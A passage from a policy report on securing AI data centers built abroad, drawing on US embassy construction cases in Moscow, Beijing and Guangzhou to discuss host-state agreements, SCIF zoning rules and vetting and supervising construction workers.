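A company's data center has none of these rights by default. Host officials can enter under local law, and Brookings notes that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. The company's equipment goes through customs like any other cargo. Tayara reports in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* that the American chip company Groq flew equipment to Saudi Arabia for a data center that opened 51 days after the contract, but the equipment still had to clear Saudi import rules and US export controls. A friendly host can speed up clearance, but faster clearance does not exempt equipment from inspection.

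The United States probably could not solve this by declaring a data center part of its embassy. The convention defines the premises by their use for the mission and forbids uses incompatible with the mission's functions. Those functions include representing the country and negotiating with the host, and selling AI services fits them poorly. An office outside the city where the embassy stands also needs the host's express consent. A host could grant embassy status by special agreement, but the protection would then come from that agreement rather than from the convention.

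### Agreements between governments

A treaty or other formal agreement could cover everything that the US–China embassy deal covered. The Gulf deals of 2025 did not visibly do so. Soon after President Trump announced them, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed what was still unknown:

- the physical and cyber security conditions on the chips
- the security information that Washington would receive
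- who could reach the data centers remotely
- the penalties for violations

The US and UAE governments announced who could use most of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity, but that is a separate question from who may build it.

The bargaining also differs from the Beijing case, where the two governments wanted the same thing from each other. The Gulf states want chips, while American companies want power, land and capital. Gulf investment in the United States gives Washington some leverage. The Saudi firm DataVolt, for example, announced plans in May 2025 to invest $20 billion in the United States. But a Saudi investor in an American data center doesn't need Saudi construction crews, so the two sides can't trade access for each other's builders.

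A company would also need the US government to negotiate on its behalf, and the government may not want the project. On November 20, 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and acknowledged that he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. Ten days later, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argued, by contrast, for building with partner countries.

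### Export licenses

The US government can attach conditions to chip export licenses, as the Commerce Department did for early shipments to the Gulf. In principle, these could require the buyer to use approved builders or admit American inspectors. Chips are installed near the end of construction, so a license could also work like the 1972 occupancy rule, with the chips arriving only after the building had passed inspection. This use of licenses is an inference from the Moscow case, not a published proposal.

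Using export licenses as leverage has two weaknesses. First, a license binds the buyer but not the host's police or customs officers. The distinction is blurred in the UAE, where the national security adviser controls G42, but a promise from G42 still does not bind the state as a treaty would. Second, the leverage lasts only while the host needs a license. Washington gave it up in the UAE when it lifted the export restrictions in July 2026, while most of the campus was still unbuilt. It had similarly given up leverage when it let Soviet diplomats move into their apartments, although it could presumably restore the export restrictions.

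The host government can also have leverage. Just Security notes that Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Brookings adds that a host could use the cost of relocating a data center to apply pressure in a diplomatic dispute.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that a host state agrees to treat as subject to another state's law. Estonia pioneered the idea with a data center in Luxembourg that hosts critical government data and services, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Monaco followed, also in Luxembourg. Both wanted a safe place abroad for government backups. Few other countries have formal data embassies, but the research firm Gartner predicts that at least 15 percent of nations in volatile regions will have data embassy agreements by 2029 (Davison, *Boom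 in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*, 2026).

Data embassies in the Gulf are partly commercial. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. G42 is offering foreign governments "digital embassies" on its own infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is the most ambitious. It would let the operators of foreign computer systems be subject only to their home country's laws and would forbid the Saudi state from intruding. The draft also includes hybrid arrangements in which Saudi courts could assist foreign ones. It was not yet law in January 2026, when Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* described both the draft and G42's offer.

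The table compares these arrangements with the embassy rules. For the data embassies, "none reported" means that neither Computer Weekly nor Semafor mentions such a term.

| Arrangement | Foreign builders | Uninspected imports | Entry by host officials | Legal control of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention alone | No right to bring them | Diplomatic bag only | Only with consent | Protects the embassy's archives and documents |
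| US–China embassy agreement | Yes, with staff immunities | Imported materials; no added customs terms reported | Only with consent, under the convention | As under the convention |
| Gulf chip deals, as known in mid-2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Export license conditions | Could require the buyer to use them | Cannot bind host customs | Cannot bind host police | Could restrict who uses the chips |
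| Saudi draft law | None reported | None reported | Would forbid state intrusion | Home country's law, in the fullest version |
| Bahrain's law and the UAE's offers | None reported | None reported | None reported | Foreign law applies to stored data |

Data embassies mainly determine which government can lawfully demand data. This is useful because a government can get data much more easily with a court order than with an implant. But legally barring the police from a data center does not protect it from equipment altered before delivery, such as a cooling controller.

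External connections are another gap. Even an embassy needs the host's consent to use a wireless transmitter. Amrik Sangha, a consultant in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia still had to address private fiber lines that would carry foreign data without monitoring. If the host controls the only cable out of the building, it can monitor or cut the traffic regardless of which law applies inside.

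A domestic law is also less firm than a treaty. "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" asked Stephen Beard, a property dealmaker in Dubai who otherwise praised the draft. A government that can grant embassy status by decree can withdraw it the same way, and a company, unlike a state, hosts no embassy whose status it could withdraw in return.

### Terms to settle before design

The owner needs to settle these terms before architects start work, because they determine which designs can be built securely. If the owner has no right to watch a precast factory, for instance, the design needs to let crews pour the concrete on site. The list of terms is an inference from the embassy cases, not a published proposal for data centers.

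1. Who builds each part, starting with whatever will be hardest to search later. This includes the structure, the buried cable and any power or cooling unit that arrives closed.
2. How many foreign workers the host will admit, how quickly it will issue visas, and what protection they have against arrest or pressure.
3. How many supervisors the owner may post. A ratio of supervisors to workers is safer than a fixed cap, and it should extend to factories that make parts for the site.
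4. Which shipments customs will leave sealed. If the host refuses to exempt them, the pre-1961 rule for diplomatic bags is a reasonable fallback: the owner can take a shipment back unopened or attend a joint inspection.
5. The same customs terms for spare parts, for as long as the building operates.
6. Who controls the gate from the first day of site work, and how fire, electrical and other official inspectors may enter with an escort.
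7. The owner's right to stop work and reject a component without paying a penalty.
8. Who builds, pays for and controls the power, water and fiber connections, and by what date.
9. Which country's law governs the data and machines, and whether the host must tell the owner about any demand for access.
10. What each side receives at each stage. The owner should hold back the chips, or whatever else the host most wants, until the building has passed inspection.
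11. What happens if someone finds an implant. The owner needs the right to remove or destroy its machines and to rebuild with its own workers, without opening a new negotiation.

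## Deciding which parts of the building to secure

An owner with the right to use its own builders and materials must still decide where to use them. An embassy has visa counters and canteens as well as code rooms, and using vetted Americans to build the whole building would be slow and expensive. US planners still divide buildings into zones, as the 1972 Moscow agreement did, but they now rate the threat first and decide how to build each zone before anyone signs a construction contract.

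### From threat rating to construction contract

Planning starts with the Security Environment Threat List, in which the State Department rates overseas posts for several dangers, including technical spying. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US intelligence community's building manual for SCIFs, requires planners to use the list for any SCIF on US diplomatic premises. The list is classified, and documents that link a rating to a particular city normally are too, so a data center developer can't simply look up the ratings for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

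Planners combine the rating with the building's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it is to a technical attack. This puts the building in one of three threat categories:

- Category I covers highly vulnerable buildings where the technical threat is high or critical.
- Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the technical threat is high.
- Category III covers buildings where the technical threat is low or medium.

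The category sets the construction rules, including who may build and with what materials.

Planners have to consider other governments besides the host. Under the specifications, a SCIF may need extra countermeasures in areas where countries posing a high or critical technical threat have diplomats. Planners must also find out who occupies adjacent buildings. China and Russia both have embassies in Abu Dhabi, so a developer there would have to consider them as well as the Emirati government.

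Next, a site security manager writes the construction security plan. An accrediting official, who later decides whether the SCIF may open, must approve the plan before anyone awards a construction contract. Ideally, the two start talking before architects design the building or buyers order materials. For embassies, the plan includes a statement of work, a labor schedule and a procurement plan, according to the State Department's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual.

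The owner needs to settle security requirements before signing the construction contract, because the contract fixes the price, the schedule and the owner's rights on site. After that, the builder can refuse any new security demand or charge for it. In Moscow, a plan stating how many supervisors the site needed would at least have shown that the contract's limit of nine was too low.

Congress added another check in 1987, the year of the Senate committee's report on Moscow. Section 160(a) of Public Law 100-204 requires the secretary of state to certify to Congress that an overseas building for classified work will be secure. The secretary must first consult the head of US intelligence, and then certifies that:

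- the department has taken adequate steps to secure the construction project itself
- the finished building will adequately protect classified information and the people who work there
- a plan exists for keeping the building secure, including the equipment and staff this will take

Under the manual, every new office building needs certification, and so does any renovation of $1 million or more that affects a controlled access area or the barriers between it and the public. No one should award a contract or begin construction until the project is certified. The department approves smaller jobs internally. Even a job under $100,000 needs this approval if it takes more than 15 person-days. The rule is sensible because a cheap repainting job can put a worker in a sensitive room for three weeks.

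The manual also lets staff make emergency repairs without asking first, but only to remove the immediate danger. They must then report who did the work and what security measures they took, and those measures must be good enough for the department to approve the work afterward. A data center would need a similar rule, since problems such as a burst cooling pipe need immediate repair.

Section 160(a) does not cover private data centers abroad, but a developer could still copy the sequence by having someone outside the construction team approve a security plan before the developer signs with a builder. This is an inference from embassy practice, not a published proposal. In Abu Dhabi, the approach could apply only to the later phases because the first two buildings are already complete.

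### Core and restricted areas

State Department rules divide an embassy's controlled access area into two grades. Core areas get the most protection, because staff may handle intelligence, cryptographic material and other especially sensitive information there. Staff may handle, store and discuss other classified information in restricted areas, although a serious technical threat can limit discussions to designated rooms. A communications room with encryption equipment would be a core area, while a political officer's office might be a restricted one.

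The specifications describe three types of compartmented areas, which separate especially sensitive programs from the rest of a SCIF. In the first type, people may only read and process the information on a screen. The second type also allows discussion, and the third allows storage. The builders therefore need to know what people will do in each room as well as how secret the information is. For example, a room for conversation needs soundproof walls, while a closed storage area where nobody talks has no acoustic requirement.

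A zone's boundary includes its floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every place where a duct, pipe or conduit passes through. Precautions can start outside that boundary. In countries with a high or critical technical threat, construction surveillance technicians, where the accrediting official requires them, begin watching uncleared workers when the first of three things starts:

1. work on public or administrative areas next to the SCIF
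2. work on the SCIF itself
3. the installation of major utilities

In countries with a lower threat, work on the adjacent areas does not trigger surveillance, but the other two kinds of work still do. Where the threat is higher, work on an ordinary corridor can require surveillance because of what is on the other side of its wall.

### Which SCIF rules are in force

Accounts conflict about the SCIF rules since 2025. Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, sets policy, and separate technical specifications contain the detailed building instructions. Version 1.5.1 of those specifications, from July 2021, was still in force in mid-2026, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a guide for government contractors by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

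The confusion began in January 2025, when the director of national intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the United States to meet Directive 705 by the end of 2028. That October, *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described the largest update to SCIF standards in 15 years, with much stronger requirements for radio shielding, and said that contractors had to prepare compliance plans by the end of the year.

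But contractors were still waiting for a revised standard in March 2026, according to ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), the record of a meeting of a government advisory committee on industrial security. On May 4, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which issues the specifications, withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. It also told contractors that a revision was coming and that existing SCIFs would not be exempt from it.

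Most likely, the government announced a deadline and a direction in 2025 but did not replace the specifications. Some recent guides are already out of date. For instance, *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, July 2026) still gives the 2028 deadline without mentioning the May withdrawal. A team designing a secure room now should work to version 1.5.1 and leave space and some money for heavier shielding.

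### How much of the Moscow chancery to replace

The Soviets had already bugged the Moscow chancery when the United States had to decide which parts of it to secure. Hyde listed the options and their estimated costs in 1990. The last column compares each cost with that of a full rebuild.

| Option | Estimate | Share of full rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three of eight floors | $202 million | 75% |
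| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | 83% |
| Tear down the building and rebuild it | $270 million | 100% |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million | 119% to 130% |

Replacing three of the eight floors would have cost three-quarters as much as replacing all eight. Going from three floors to five would have added $23 million, or $11.5 million a floor, and going from five to eight another $45 million, or $15 million a floor. Much of the cost was evidently fixed, probably because every option required American crews, imported materials and a guarded site. Hyde called the estimates unreliable, partly because nobody had done detailed studies, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even so, securing half of a building would probably cost more than half as much as securing all of it.

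The White House chose the full rebuild in December 1989, but Congress would not pay for it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16–0 against it, and many members thought it wasteful to demolish a nearly finished building. Some wanted to finish the chancery for unclassified work and move classified work elsewhere, since Moscow was short of decent offices and housing. The administration replied that prospective tenants weren't interested, and that converting the offices into apartments would cost far more than building new ones.

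Hyde conceded that no American embassy had an entirely secure building. He still wanted one in Moscow, because he thought bugs in unclassified offices would do serious harm. Personnel files, schedules and overheard quarrels could help the KGB find an employee to recruit. He also doubted that people could keep every hint of classified work inside a few special rooms, which were often cramped and inconvenient.

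This is a good argument against ignoring the unclassified floors, but it doesn't show that they need the same construction as a code room. Hyde also argued that the Soviets would not have spent so much on bugging the nonsensitive areas unless they expected a return. They may have expected one from those areas themselves, but devices on the lower floors could also have been a route to the upper ones, as in the tunnel plan that Sheymov described.

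Some of Hyde's opponents would rather live with Soviet bugs from the 1970s than give the KGB a chance to install better ones. He answered that Americans had recently removed microphones that had apparently been in the Leningrad consulate for decades and still worked. Demolition would also let investigators study the bugs. Crews couldn't use explosives beside the new apartments, so they would have to take the building apart slowly, at a cost of about $10 million. Engineers had already removed so many devices that they worried about the strength of the structure.

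Even the full rebuild would have put the new chancery on the existing foundation, as Hyde makes clear, despite describing the rebuild elsewhere as starting over. A few critics objected to keeping the foundation for security reasons. The administration thought it could limit the risk, and pointed out that the Soviets might penetrate a new foundation too.

The government eventually chose a partial rebuild. American crews removed the top floors, added four new ones and a penthouse for classified work, and left the lower floors for unclassified work. The new floors rested on the Soviet foundation and lower frame, whose columns no American could fully inspect. The most important boundary in the building was now between the highest Soviet-built floor and the lowest American-built one. Every pipe, cable and elevator shaft that crossed it was a possible path for a signal.

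### Separate buildings in Beijing

The planners of the Beijing embassy could choose the zones before construction began. American workers built the eight-story chancery, while Chinese workers helped build other parts of the compound. Unlike the secure part of the Moscow building, the chancery therefore didn't have to stand on floors that uncleared crews had built.

Separate buildings are easier to guard than separate floors. Each can have its own fence and gate, and a worker who turns up at the wrong building is conspicuous. Fewer paths connect the zones, and most of them are buried utilities and covered walkways. But this layout needs more land, which can be hard to get, as it was in Moscow.

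The usual figure for the project's size, about 500,000 square feet, covers the whole embassy and so overstates the secure space. Dawn's 2006 article credits Americans with the key parts of the embassy but leaves unclear who dug and poured the chancery's foundation. The foundation matters because a building that is secure above ground can still have a conduit underneath it that nobody on the American side has checked.

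### A zoning plan for a data center

The same approach can work for a data center, although the plan below is inferred from embassy practice and is not a published proposal. For each space, the owner asks what an implant there could reach and how hard it would be to find later. Suppose a building has 20,000 square meters of floor space. The areas in this example are invented, and real buildings vary widely.

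| Space | Square meters | What an implant could do | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key storage | 50 | Copy the keys that unlock the weights | Core |
| Control rooms | 350 | Capture administrators' passwords and conversations | Core |
| Network exits, where fiber leaves the building | 400 | Send out weights at high speed, or hide the traffic | Core |
| Accelerator halls, which hold the AI chips | 11,000 | Read or alter a model through a changed server or cable | Restricted |
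| Power and cooling controls | 700 | Shut down the machines, or get into their network | Restricted |
| Power and cooling plant | 5,000 | Interrupt operation | Outer |
| Offices, corridors and loading docks | 2,500 | Learn about staff, schedules and deliveries | Outer |

The core takes up 800 square meters, or 4 percent of the floor area. It is small enough to put in a separate building, as in Beijing, and to build under the strictest labor and material rules without delaying the halls.

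The accelerator halls can go in the second grade, even though the weights are there in usable form, if the owner controls every network exit and searches people for storage drives as they leave. An implant in the hall then has few ways to send out a whole model. This works only if the owner knows about every exit. A spare fiber in a buried conduit would defeat it, so trusted staff have to watch the laying of all conduits, including those under the outer zone. The servers and network equipment also need strict controls wherever they are.

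Different parts of the building's shell need different levels of security. A listening device hidden in a column of an accelerator hall would pick up little speech, so ordinary local construction may be acceptable there as long as someone inspects what goes into the concrete. The walls around the control rooms and key storage should be built to full embassy standards.

Power and cooling machinery should be zoned separately from its controls. A pump can be in the outer zone, where local mechanics can reach it, but the computer that controls it belongs in the restricted zone. A factory-assembled unit that arrives closed should have the same security grade as whatever it connects to, even if it stands outdoors. The SCIF specifications similarly warn that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim a prefabricated room meets the standard.

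Protection against compromising emanations has to be designed in from the start. The SCIF specifications require a specialist to review the plans and, as far as practicable, to build any countermeasures into the design. Adding them later can mean tearing out finished walls, as a contractors' representative complained at the ISOO meeting. He also criticized a draft government tool for assessing these risks because it seemed to rate nearly everything as high: "If everything's high risk, nothing is high risk." Zoning helps avoid this by showing where shielding is worth its cost. In a data center, the rooms most worth shielding are probably the key storage and control rooms, which are small and handle short secrets. Shielding an entire accelerator hall would cost much more, and a wide guarded strip around it may be a better first measure.

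The outer zone also has a security purpose. The specifications require every SCIF outside the United States to have at least one additional layer that improves the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify. Most large data centers already have a fence, but it is useful only if the owner, rather than the builder, decides who comes through the gate.

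A campus built in phases also needs security boundaries between finished and unfinished buildings. When workers renovate an existing SCIF, the specifications require barriers that keep them away from its operations and block their view. The same precaution makes sense when a crew builds one hall beside another that already runs models. The owner could also install shared power and fiber lines early, so that later crews don't have to dig next to the core building.

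### When most of the building is sensitive

One objection to zoning is that a data center is mostly sensitive space. An embassy can keep its secrets on a few floors, but a data center exists to house its accelerator halls. In the example above, the core and restricted zones make up 12,500 of the 20,000 square meters, or 62.5 percent. That is the same share as five floors out of eight, and replacing five floors in Moscow would have saved only 17 percent of the cost of a full rebuild.

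The Moscow figures can't be used to predict the cost of a data center, because crews would not have to dismantle a bugged building first. But the objection is correct about the halls. Dividing a hall into secure and ordinary sections would achieve little, because the same network, cooling pipes and technicians usually serve both. If any part of a hall holds frontier model weights, the owner should treat the whole hall as sensitive.

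The owner can still vary the kind of protection and when it starts. While a hall is empty, trusted inspectors can concentrate on the foundations, conduits and anything that arrives closed up. The owner can tighten controls when crews begin installing network cable, and again before the first servers arrive. This is less strict than embassy practice for a core area, and the owner would accept the risk that an early crew hides something the inspectors miss. That risk is easier to accept in a hall than in a control room, because a device hidden in the concrete still needs a connection to the machines before it can steal a model.

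How much of that risk is tolerable depends on what the data center does. For a site that trains frontier models or stores unreleased ones, the whole main building should probably be one secure zone, with only the outdoor plant and separate offices outside it. The three-zone plan is easier to justify for a site that only runs released models.

Hyde's warning about unclassified offices applies to both kinds of site. Staff lists, shift schedules and maintenance records would help a spy choose whom to bribe or threaten, even if no computer in the outer offices can access a model. The owner can keep those records in the core building or off-site without any rebuilding.

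## Choosing and supervising the workforce

US rules for secure sites abroad set the level of trust required for each construction job. They are strictest about finish work, which hides whatever is behind it.

### Who may do which job

The public workforce rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The memorandum introducing the current version, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, lists changes only to the chapter of forms and plans, so the 2020 rules should still apply.

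The specifications have one chapter on SCIFs under an ambassador's authority, such as those at embassies and consulates, and another on SCIFs elsewhere abroad, such as those on military bases. The table follows the second chapter because it is more explicit. For embassies, separate State Department standards set the clearance level for finish work.

| Work | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| General construction of a SCIF | US citizens and US firms. On a military base, the accrediting official may allow foreign workers, with extra precautions |
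| Major utilities and feeder lines for a new building | Uncleared workers, while construction surveillance technicians watch |
| Finish work, Category III | Secret-cleared Americans |
| Finish work, Categories I and II | Top Secret-cleared Americans |
| Heavy demolition and debris removal at an existing building | Uncleared workers, with technicians or cleared escorts |
| Renovation of SCIF space in an existing building | Top Secret-cleared workers, or Secret-cleared workers with a Top Secret-cleared escort |

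These rules are stricter than the policy they implement, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). For finish work abroad, that policy requires only a Secret clearance, whatever the threat, and lets officials accept an escort in place of the clearance. It also calls for US citizens and firms only "to the greatest extent practical."

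The specifications bar nationals of a country from any work on a SCIF if the State Department rates that country a critical threat for technical spying or includes it in its Prohibited Countries Matrix. At embassies, a critical rating for human spying also triggers the ban. The ban applies to the SCIF rather than the whole compound, so an embassy can still use local crews on its ordinary buildings.

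Before uncleared workers start, they give the site security manager their personal details, proof of citizenship and, where local law allows, fingerprints. For foreigners, the manager also asks the host country's agencies about criminal or subversive records and has the CIA's files checked. The host's answer is of little use if the host is the likely spy, because its agencies probably wouldn't report a worker they had recruited. If a worker leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the manager must report the departure for a counterintelligence review.

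### Which companies may win the contract

Congress set a separate rule for companies in the Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act of 1986. The current text, *Diplomatic construction program* in the U.S. Code, limits diplomatic construction contracts worth more than $25 million to American firms and joint ventures in which Americans own at least 51 percent of the assets. The same limit applies to projects of any size that involve technical security, unless the technology is low-level.

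The firm must fill at least 65 percent of the supervisory posts on the site with US citizens. It may subcontract up to half the value of the contract, and this section of the act contains no citizenship rule for laborers.

Congress has loosened the preference. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the threshold rose from $5 million to $10 million in 1991 and to $25 million in December 2024. The 2024 amendment also lowered the required share of American supervisors, which had been 80 percent. The preference now applies only if at least three qualified firms bid, up from two, so it is more likely to lapse on projects that few firms want. It also doesn't apply in countries whose laws prohibit American contractors, but the secretary of state must first tell Congress what he has done to persuade the host country to allow them.

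The act doesn't cover private data centers, but an AI company could write a similar supervisor quota into its contract with a local builder such as Khazna. This is an inference from the act, not a published proposal. The quota would help only if the supervisors knew what to look for.

### Technicians and guards

Construction surveillance technicians are trained in the building trades as well as in surveillance, because they need to know what a normal junction box looks like to notice an abnormal one. The triggers described earlier for starting surveillance, which include the installation of major utilities, apply to sites outside an ambassador's authority. The public text of the embassy chapter doesn't list utilities as a trigger. A data center should follow the stricter version, under which someone watches where utilities enter the perimeter and whenever crews fill a trench, because a buried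 conduit could hide a spare fiber.

Cleared American guards need a Secret clearance, or Top Secret at an embassy. They control the gates and make random checks inside for electronics and other prohibited items. Local guards may search people and bags under American supervision, but they can't move around the site without an escort.

The specifications set no ratio of escorts to construction workers. The site security manager decides the number of escorts case by case and records it in the construction security plan. Two SCIF designers, Bonham and Brown, warn in their 2025 article *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* that officials interpret the rules differently from one project to the next. The number of escorts at one embassy is therefore only a rough guide to what an official would require at another.

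If every contractor on the job has a Top Secret clearance, the rules do not require surveillance technicians. Guards are still needed to keep outsiders and prohibited goods away. Dropping the technicians frees scarce staff, but it may leave nobody independent watching the people who do the most sensitive work.

### Cleared crews in Moscow and Beijing

Americans went to Moscow in the 1980s to build the embassy's sensitive rooms, but choosing the right workers for the interior came too late to help. Hartman told ADST that the Americans eventually "called it quits" because there was no way to cleanse the building.

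The 1990s rebuild was far stricter. The lead contractor, the consortium Zachry, Parsons and Sundt, had no public phone number and made its workers sign secrecy oaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The contractors needed Top Secret clearances. Deseret News' *Is U.S. Chancery Rising Again in Moscow?* describes about 300 workers in a barbed-wire compound within the embassy compound, with their own cafeteria, barber shop, game room and clinic. The press attaché, the only person allowed to speak about the project, had never been inside.

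The workers were free to leave, so Russian intelligence could presumably still approach them in the city. The newspaper mentions "American and other foreign workers," each cleared by US security agencies. This mix of nationalities fits Russia's 1992 agreement to a "largely" American workforce.

In Beijing the builders changed crews partway through. ENR, a construction trade magazine, visited while the Chinese subcontractor, Beijing Construction Engineering Group, was still on the site. The plan had three phases:

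1. The Chinese company framed an administration building and built the foundations of the eight-story chancery.
2. The Americans would then "sterilize the site, removing all foreign workers and materials," in the words of the State Department's project director, P.K. Bagchi. About 300 Top Secret-cleared workers would spend two years building the chancery with American materials, and special teams would install certain items.
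3. Chinese crews would return for finishing work, landscaping, the perimeter buildings and the garage.

ENR reports that a Chinese company built the chancery's foundation, a point Dawn had left unclear. The most secure building in the compound therefore stands on concrete that uncleared workers poured. The Americans evidently accepted this risk, perhaps because they could watch each pour, unlike the casting of the Moscow columns. ENR does not specify where the returning crews would do their finishing work, but it was presumably in the less sensitive buildings, since finish work in the chancery would have given them the opportunity that the change of crews removed.

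Guarding the site is easier after a complete handover from uncleared to cleared crews than when the crews are mixed, because a guard can treat any uncleared person or unapproved pallet as out of place. But construction has to stop for the search and then wait for the cleared crew, which can't start early.

The cleared crew was a small part of the workforce. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *New Embassy Complex in Beijing Fact Sheet* lists 10,000 local workers who assisted in construction, about 33 for each of the 300 Americans planned. Using Dawn's figure of about 500 Americans, the ratio is still about 20 to one. The local total is probably everyone who worked there over four years rather than a daily headcount.

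Guangzhou was a smaller version of the same arrangement. More than 800 Chinese and American workers built the new U.S. consulate between October 2009 and June 2013, under one American and one Chinese general contractor, according to the consulate's *Consulate General Fact Sheet*. The fact sheet does not break down the workforce by nationality or clearance. If all 800 had been on site at once and needed watching as closely as the Soviets watched Americans in Washington, the job would have required 240 watchers.

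### How many watchers a data center campus would need

Suppose a campus has 5,000 builders on site at a time. The number is illustrative. The supervision ratios at the two embassy sites would then imply:

- at the Soviet ratio in Washington, 5,000 × 30/100 = 1,500 watchers
- at the American ratio in Moscow, between 5,000/40 = 125 and 5,000/20 = 250 watchers

The American number is affordable, but that level of supervision failed. A private company probably could not match the Soviet number, which counts only people on duty. If one in five is on leave or sick at any time, the owner has to employ 1,875 people to keep 1,500 on duty.

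Zoning reduces the number. In the example building from the previous section, the core zone takes up 4 percent of the floor area, the restricted zone 58.5 percent and the outer zone 37.5 percent. If the builders are spread in proportion to floor area, 200 work in the core, 2,925 in the restricted zone and 1,875 in the outer zone. The owner could use only cleared workers in the core, the Soviet ratio in the restricted zone, and one watcher for every 20 builders in the outer zone.

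The owner could reduce the number of watchers further by applying the Soviet ratio only to restricted-zone crews while they do work that will be hard to check later, such as laying cable, filling a trench or closing a wall. Perhaps a third of the restricted-zone crews are doing such work at any moment, though that share is a guess. The owner could assign one watcher for every 20 workers in the other crews.

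| Approach | Watchers | Cleared builders |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ratio everywhere | 1,500 | 0 |
| Soviet ratio throughout the restricted zone | About 970 | 200 |
| Soviet ratio only for work that is hard to check later | About 480 | 200 |
| American ratio in Moscow | 125 to 250 | 0 |

The third approach looks like the best compromise, though it is inferred from embassy practice and is not a published proposal. It depends on a schedule of where the watchers need to be each morning, and on the owner's right to stop a crew that starts closing a wall early. The floor-area assumption is crude because control rooms take more labor per square meter than a generator yard, so the core crew would probably be larger than 200.

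Nobody has shown that three watchers for every ten builders is the right ratio. The Soviets apparently found the microphones that Americans hid in their bricks, which is evidence that the ratio was sufficient when combined with their other precautions, but half as many watchers might also have been enough.

### Where the workers would come from

Cleared builders were scarce even for embassies. Bagchi told ENR that "construction worker SWAT teams" with clearances moved from project to project around the world, but that there were too few of them for the number of embassies under construction. The contractor held open houses to find new people. Clearing a pool of 1,200 could take up to 5,000 interviews, or about four per person. At that rate, the 680 watchers and cleared builders in the third approach would take about 2,800 interviews, and a fully cleared workforce of 5,000 would take almost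 21,000.

The State Department uses contractors for some of its construction monitoring. It has awarded two companies contracts to monitor construction sites and secure cargo for places such as China, Russia, Vietnam and Cuba, according to G2Xchange's *Construction Security Monitoring Services*. Both companies need a Top Secret facility clearance. A data center in the Gulf would compete with embassies for the same security staff.

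An AI company also can't simply buy clearances. The US government grants them to people who need classified information for government work, so a purely commercial data center would need a government sponsor. Otherwise the company would have to do its own vetting, without access to intelligence files. It could still check identities, work histories and debts, which would be much better than no vetting.

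In the Gulf, most of the builders would be neither Americans nor citizens of the host country. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, and its construction crews come largely from South Asia. A background check on one crew might therefore involve several governments with very uneven records. Migrant workers' visas usually depend on an employer, so the employer, and through it the host state, can pressure them. But migrants have no special loyalty to the host's intelligence service, whereas the Soviet crews in Moscow worked for a state contractor.

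Workers from close allies could fill some of the gap. The specifications reserve SCIF finish work for Americans, but a private owner could accept, for example, British or Australian electricians cleared by their own governments. The Moscow rebuild is a partial precedent. Congress also made an exception for a friendly host country in 1990, when it exempted the embassy in Ottawa from the contractor preference. This idea is also an inference, not a published proposal for data centers.

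Factory-built modules would also help by moving labor off the site. A plant in the United States that assembles power or cooling units can have one gate and a stable staff whom the owner has known for years. But the work still has to be supervised at the factory, just as the specifications for a SCIF apply wherever it is fabricated. An owner who can't put inspectors in the factory would do better to have the unit assembled on site.

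Some specialists have no vetted substitute. The engineer who starts up a particular maker's chillers may be one of a handful in the region, and he arrives when the building is nearly complete. Embassies have a similar difficulty. Bonham and Brown note that once a SCIF has interim approval to operate, everyone who enters must have the right clearance or a constant escort, which complicates the last repairs. A data center owner should budget for escorts during testing as well as construction.

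### When the insider has a clearance

Bryan Underwood, a cleared American guard with a Top Secret clearance, was responsible for keeping Chinese intelligence out of the Guangzhou site. After losing a large sum in the stock market in March 2011, he planned to sell China's Ministry of State Security photographs, information and access for $3 million to $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Consulate Guard Pleads Guilty*.

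He smuggled a camera into the compound, photographed a restricted building, listed the security upgrades and drew a diagram of the surveillance cameras. He also worked out how Chinese agents could enter a building unnoticed to install listening devices. A guard at the ministry's office refused to take his letter, so he left it out in his apartment, hoping Chinese agents would search the place.

US investigators found no evidence that he passed on any secrets. The Associated Press' *Ex-US guard in China gets 9-year prison sentence* reported that the judge called his attempt "the most half-baked treason I've ever heard of." But his plan was poor only in how he approached the buyer, and a more careful man in the same post could have done serious damage. He had also received his clearance before his losses. Vetting at the start of a project can't detect a motive that appears a year later, so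 the owner has to keep vetting workers after they are hired.

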